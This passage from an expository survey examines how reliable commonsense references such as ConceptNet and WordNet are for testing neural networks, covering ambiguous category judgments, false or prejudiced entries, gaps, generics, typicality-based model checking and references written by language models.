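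These percentages don't show how often chains fail in general, because Hampton chose objects that he expected to break them about a quarter of the time. Some links in the second experiment, such as "birds are pets", also don't belong in a taxonomy. All 17 students who agreed with that link said that a vulture is a bird but not a pet. However, WordNet does place chair below furniture, so the car seat is a problem for it.

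Ambiguous words could explain some of the results. Fifteen of 18 students called a car headlight a lamp but not furniture, perhaps because they took "lamp" to mean any light in the first judgement and a household object in the second. Hampton reasoned that students who kept to the household sense would reject such an object both times. He checked the 44 objects that between 25% and 75% of the students had placed in the narrower category but not the broader one. In the remaining answers, students rejected both categories 230 times but accepted both 232 times, so he concluded that ambiguity could account for no more than about half of these objects. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the car seat, which eight of the other ten students accepted as both a chair and furniture.

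Hampton's explanation is that people hear "a chair is a kind of furniture" as "typically true" and judge it by shared features. Chairs and furniture have legs and stand in homes. Car seats and chairs have a back and are for sitting on. Neither set of features connects car seats with furniture. A cut-off on the distance between vectors can similarly accept that A is a B and that B is a C but reject that A is a C. This makes distances a poor match for an ontology, but it may make them a better match for people's judgments.

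Borderline cases may have no correct entry. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students about 540 pairs in two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their answers between sessions. Combined categories are also a problem. According to the review *Thinking Intuitively*, what people count as a "sport which is a game" differs systematically from the overlap between what they call sports and what they call games.

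A network trained on human writing may therefore classify "car seats are furniture" as false because it has learned how people use the words. To compare the network with people, researchers should ask people about the conclusion directly instead of deriving it from two other entries.

### False and prejudiced entries

Some entries are wrong. *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis* (2013) reports that version 4 of ConceptNet contained IsA(desk, school). The software had turned the sentence "Schools have desks" into "Desk is a type of school", probably because of a programming error. The researchers found the mistake while searching for chains of relations. When one thing was near a second and the second was part of a third, ConceptNet listed the first as a kind of the third in 253 of 4,252 cases, as with desk, classroom and school. Most of the conclusions the researchers examined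 were false or nonsensical. The same kind of search could clean a reference before anyone uses it to test a network.

*From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022) cites an evaluation in which people judged 15.5% of ConceptNet's assertions "false" or "vague". If a test set had the same share of bad entries, a network that correctly rejected all of them could score at most 84.5%. Databases that a program extracts from text can be much worse. For *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020), crowdworkers judged 3,000 random triples from each of several databases. They accepted only 41.7% of those from TransOMCS, which was built this way, while ConceptNet's accuracy was reasonably high.

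A sensible entry can also have an arbitrary relation. *ACCORD* (2024) points out that ConceptNet links playing lacrosse to "fun" with Causes but playing tennis to "fun" with UsedFor. A network that gave both sports the same relation would disagree with ConceptNet on one of them.

Other entries record prejudice as common sense. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, collected more than 100,000 triples from ConceptNet 5.7 about 329 groups of people, defined by origin, religion, gender or profession. One of the triples was RelatedTo(lawyer, dishonest). The researchers turned each triple into a sentence, hid the name of the group, and ran two automatic classifiers. One measured whether the sentence was positive or negative in tone (sentiment), and the other whether it showed high or low regard for the group. They did the same with about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB,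 a collection of general statements from the web:

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative in sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative in regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Sentiment classifier agrees with people | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Regard classifier agrees with people | 75.4% | 60.9% |

The first two rows are rough estimates and include flattering statements as well as hostile ones. On 3,000 ConceptNet triples that people had also labelled, the sentiment classifier flagged 26% of the prejudiced ones, and 53% of its flags were correct. It therefore flagged about half as many triples as people did (0.26/0.53). The regard classifier flagged about twice as many. The people agreed only moderately with one another.

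A network that does not connect lawyers with dishonesty would lose a point when scored against this reference. Deleting every flagged triple, however, can lower the quality of what a network generates. After Mehrabi and colleagues retrained a triple-generating network on a filtered version of ConceptNet, the share of its output that people considered neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but its quality score fell from 55.8 to 49.9.

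### Missing entries and word senses

Gaps are probably a bigger problem than false entries. *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* used an English part of ConceptNet in which 1.4 million concepts had an average of 4.3 assertions each, and more than half had only one. Mehrabi and colleagues found that some groups of people had thousands of triples and others had none. WordNet 3.0 dates from 2006, so it has no entry for covid, as Loureiro and Jorge note.

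Many tests make the closed-world assumption, treating every triple missing from the reference as false. Suppose a network gives 100 answers, 80 of them true, and the reference contains 60% of those 80. The network then scores 48%, and 32 of its 52 apparent errors are true answers missing from the reference.

Gaps in the reference can even reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose the reference contains 80% of obvious truths but only 30% of less obvious ones. Network A gives 80 true answers, half of them obvious, and gets 44 points. Network B gives only 70, all obvious, and gets 56. Checking whether the expected answer is among a network's first ten helps when that answer isn't ranked first, but it doesn't give credit for true answers that the reference lacks. Giving that credit requires human judges or a more complete reference.

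Word senses have a similar effect. WordNet has a sense of "mouse" that means a timid person, and for that sense Loureiro and Jorge's extended version of BERT outputs "shy person". If the reference covers only the rodent, this good answer is counted as an error. ConceptNet's entries are usually plain words with no sense specified, so combining them can also produce false conclusions. For example, "a wireless mouse is a mouse" and "a mouse is a rodent" together imply that a wireless mouse is a rodent.

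To avoid this, Loureiro and Jorge went back to the sentences volunteers had typed in for ConceptNet and used a program to choose the WordNet sense of each word. They discarded triples they could not match to the sentence. This makes the test more precise, but the program can choose the wrong sense, and discarding triples leaves new gaps.

### "Birds fly" and "birds lay eggs"

"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". Hampton notes that people readily accept "Fruit grows on trees" and "Vehicles have wheels", even though strawberries don't grow on trees and hovercraft don't have wheels. He concludes that people also accept statements about categories, such as "chairs are furniture", despite exceptions. Most of his students would presumably have said no if they had been shown the counterexamples and asked whether *all* chairs are furniture.

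An ontology that turns generics into "every" therefore contains rules that people never accepted. Replacing "every" with "most" doesn't solve the problem. "Birds lay eggs" is true, although males and chicks don't, while "Birds are female" is false. More birds are female than lay eggs, so no fixed percentage can make the first statement true and the second false.

This tolerance for exceptions also makes prejudice hard to refute. A single honest lawyer disproves "all lawyers are dishonest", but a speaker who says "lawyers are dishonest" can dismiss the honest one as an exception, just as the penguin is an exception to "birds fly". Checking a reference made of generics therefore requires evidence about the group as a whole, not just a search for counterexamples.

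A fair test of whether a network has learned "birds fly" would include separate questions about ordinary birds and penguins, with different correct answers.

### Ranking birds by typicality

Logicians have a way to state defaults such as "birds fly" precisely. In *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences*, Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021) write "typical birds fly" as

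T(Bird) ⊑ Fly

where T(Bird) is the set of the most typical birds, and ⊑ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Their logic uses a preferential semantics, which ranks cases from more to less typical. Each concept has its own ranking, so a penguin can be an untypical bird and a perfectly typical penguin. "Typical birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "typical penguins don't fly" can then all be true.

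To obtain a ranking from a trained network, Giordano and colleagues treat a neuron as a concept and its activity as a measure of typicality:

x is a more typical bird than x′ if y(x) > y(x′)

where y(x) is the activity of the "bird" neuron for input x. Here is an example with invented activities for four photographs:

| Photograph | "Bird" neuron | "Flies" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.95 | 0.90 |
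| gull | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| penguin | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| car | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Suppose a concept applies when its activity is above 0.5. The robin, gull and penguin are then birds, and "all birds fly" fails because the penguin does not count as flying. The robin has the highest activity for "bird", so it is the only member of T(Bird). It also counts as flying, so "typical birds fly" holds. Checking a statement against the inputs in this way is called model checking.

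Typicality can also come from a list of weighted defaults. In another example, a bird gets 20 points for flying, 50 for wings and 50 for feathers. A robin then scores 120 and a penguin 100, so the robin is the more typical bird. For penguins, flying has a weight of −70 and being black a weight of 50. A black penguin that can't fly scores 50, while one that could fly would score −20.

A neuron's weighted sum works in much the same way. If the neuron's activity always rises with the sum, ranking inputs by either gives the same order. Giordano and colleagues use this to prove that, under certain conditions, a network is equivalent to a set of weighted defaults, in which a connection from a "wings" neuron to a "bird" neuron means "typical birds have wings".

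Bartoli, Botta and colleagues (2022), in *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models*, tried model checking on a network that had learned to recognise four emotions from measurements of facial muscles. The rules came from psychologists' findings about which muscles each emotion involves. The researchers rounded activities to steps of one fifth, so many faces could tie for most typical. Of the 1,194 test images, 255 were typical happy faces. The rule that such faces smile with a strength of at least 3/5 had one counterexample, but when the required strength was 4/5, it had 35. A researcher therefore has to choose the required strength before deciding whether the network satisfies the rule.

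For a smaller network, they checked all 131,072 combinations of 17 yes-or-no muscle measurements. Four of the 1,446 typical cases broke the rule that a typical happy face has raised cheeks or a smile. None of the four occurred in the photographs, so checking only the photographs would have missed them.

The method is limited as a test of commonsense relations because it requires a neuron with a known meaning, and Giordano and colleagues admit that the meaning of hidden neurons is usually unknown. In a language network, a probe for "bird" could replace the neuron, but the ranking would then depend on the probe.

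High activity may also reflect how easy something is to recognise. For example, the penguin's distinctive shape might raise its activity for "bird" from 0.70 to 0.97. The penguin would then be the most typical bird, and "typical birds fly" would fail even though the network's activities for flight had not changed. So it makes sense to first compare the network's typicality ranking with people's ratings.

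Preferential semantics suits defaults such as flight, but it doesn't cover every generic that people accept, such as "birds lay eggs". If typical birds lay eggs, then typical birds are female, because only females lay eggs. We would then have to accept "birds are female" as well.

### References written by language models

Language models can write entries far faster than volunteers. GPT-4o filled in Xiong's table of animals and attributes, and GPT-4 supplied one of the sets of parents that Keser and colleagues gave to CLIP. Loureiro and Jorge describe ATOMIC-10x, a commonsense database built from GPT-3's text, with a second model filtering out poor entries. They call it the largest and most accurate semi-automatic commonsense database at the time. Their own extended version of BERT produced 23,088 new triples from 36,505 questions.

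Such references fill gaps, but they bring back some of the problems of testing networks in words. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) warns that GPT-3's lists of concepts are "not always reliable" and that a second run may not reproduce them. Current models are more accurate, but a researcher should still save the exact list used in an experiment.

Mistakes in one reference can also carry over into resources built from it. Mehrabi and colleagues examined COMeT, a language model fine-tuned on ConceptNet to generate new triples. The regard classifier marked about 25% of COMeT's statements about religious groups as negative on average, whereas no group in ConceptNet exceeded about 17%. Part of the increase may come from the procedure, because the researchers collected ten answers for every relation, including relations that make little sense for a group of people, such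 as Causes.

A network's agreement with a model-written reference is hard to interpret because both may have learned from the same text. Suppose that a network and the model that wrote the reference each judge 20% of a set of yes-or-no statements wrongly:

| | Statements on which they agree | Share of those that both judge correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 68% | 94% |
| Errors are the same | 100% | 80% |

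If the network and the reference share the same errors, they agree perfectly, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of truth. Reporting bias could cause shared errors, since two models trained on text that often mentions black sheep might both overestimate how common black sheep are. The most extreme case would be testing BERT against triples that BERT had produced. To find shared errors, people need to check a random sample of the statements on which the network and the reference agree, as well as those on which they differ.

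### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

Suppose a reference contains IsA(mouse, rodent), but a probe on a network's vectors rejects the pair. A researcher can look for the cause in this order:

1. **The entry.** Ask several people whether a mouse is a rodent, and whether this is true of all mice or only typical ones. If the reference derived the triple from others, ask about the conclusion directly.
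2. **The word sense.** Look at the sentences from which the vectors came. If they are about computers, the probe may have been right to reject the pair.
3. **The wording.** Try other sentences about the animal, and ask the network the question in several ways. If the result changes, the mismatch depends on the wording.
4. **The measuring method.** Test the probe on similar pairs that the network gets right when asked in words. If the probe rejects those too, it may be unable to read a relation that the network can use.
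5. **The network.** If the mismatch survives these checks, it is good evidence that the network lacks the relation or represents it wrongly.

Checking the reference entry first saves work because a correction applies to every network that researchers later test against the same reference. Checking the word's sense comes before checking the question's wording because it is pointless to rephrase a question about the wrong kind of mouse.

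Matches need checking as well, because reviewing only the mismatches can raise a network's score but never lower it. Suppose that a network matches the reference on 700 of 1,000 triples, and reviewers find that the reference is wrong in 100 of the 300 mismatches. The score rises from 70% to 80%. But if 5% of the matches are with false entries such as IsA(desk, school), the network is wrong on those 35 triples too, and its correct score is 76.5%.
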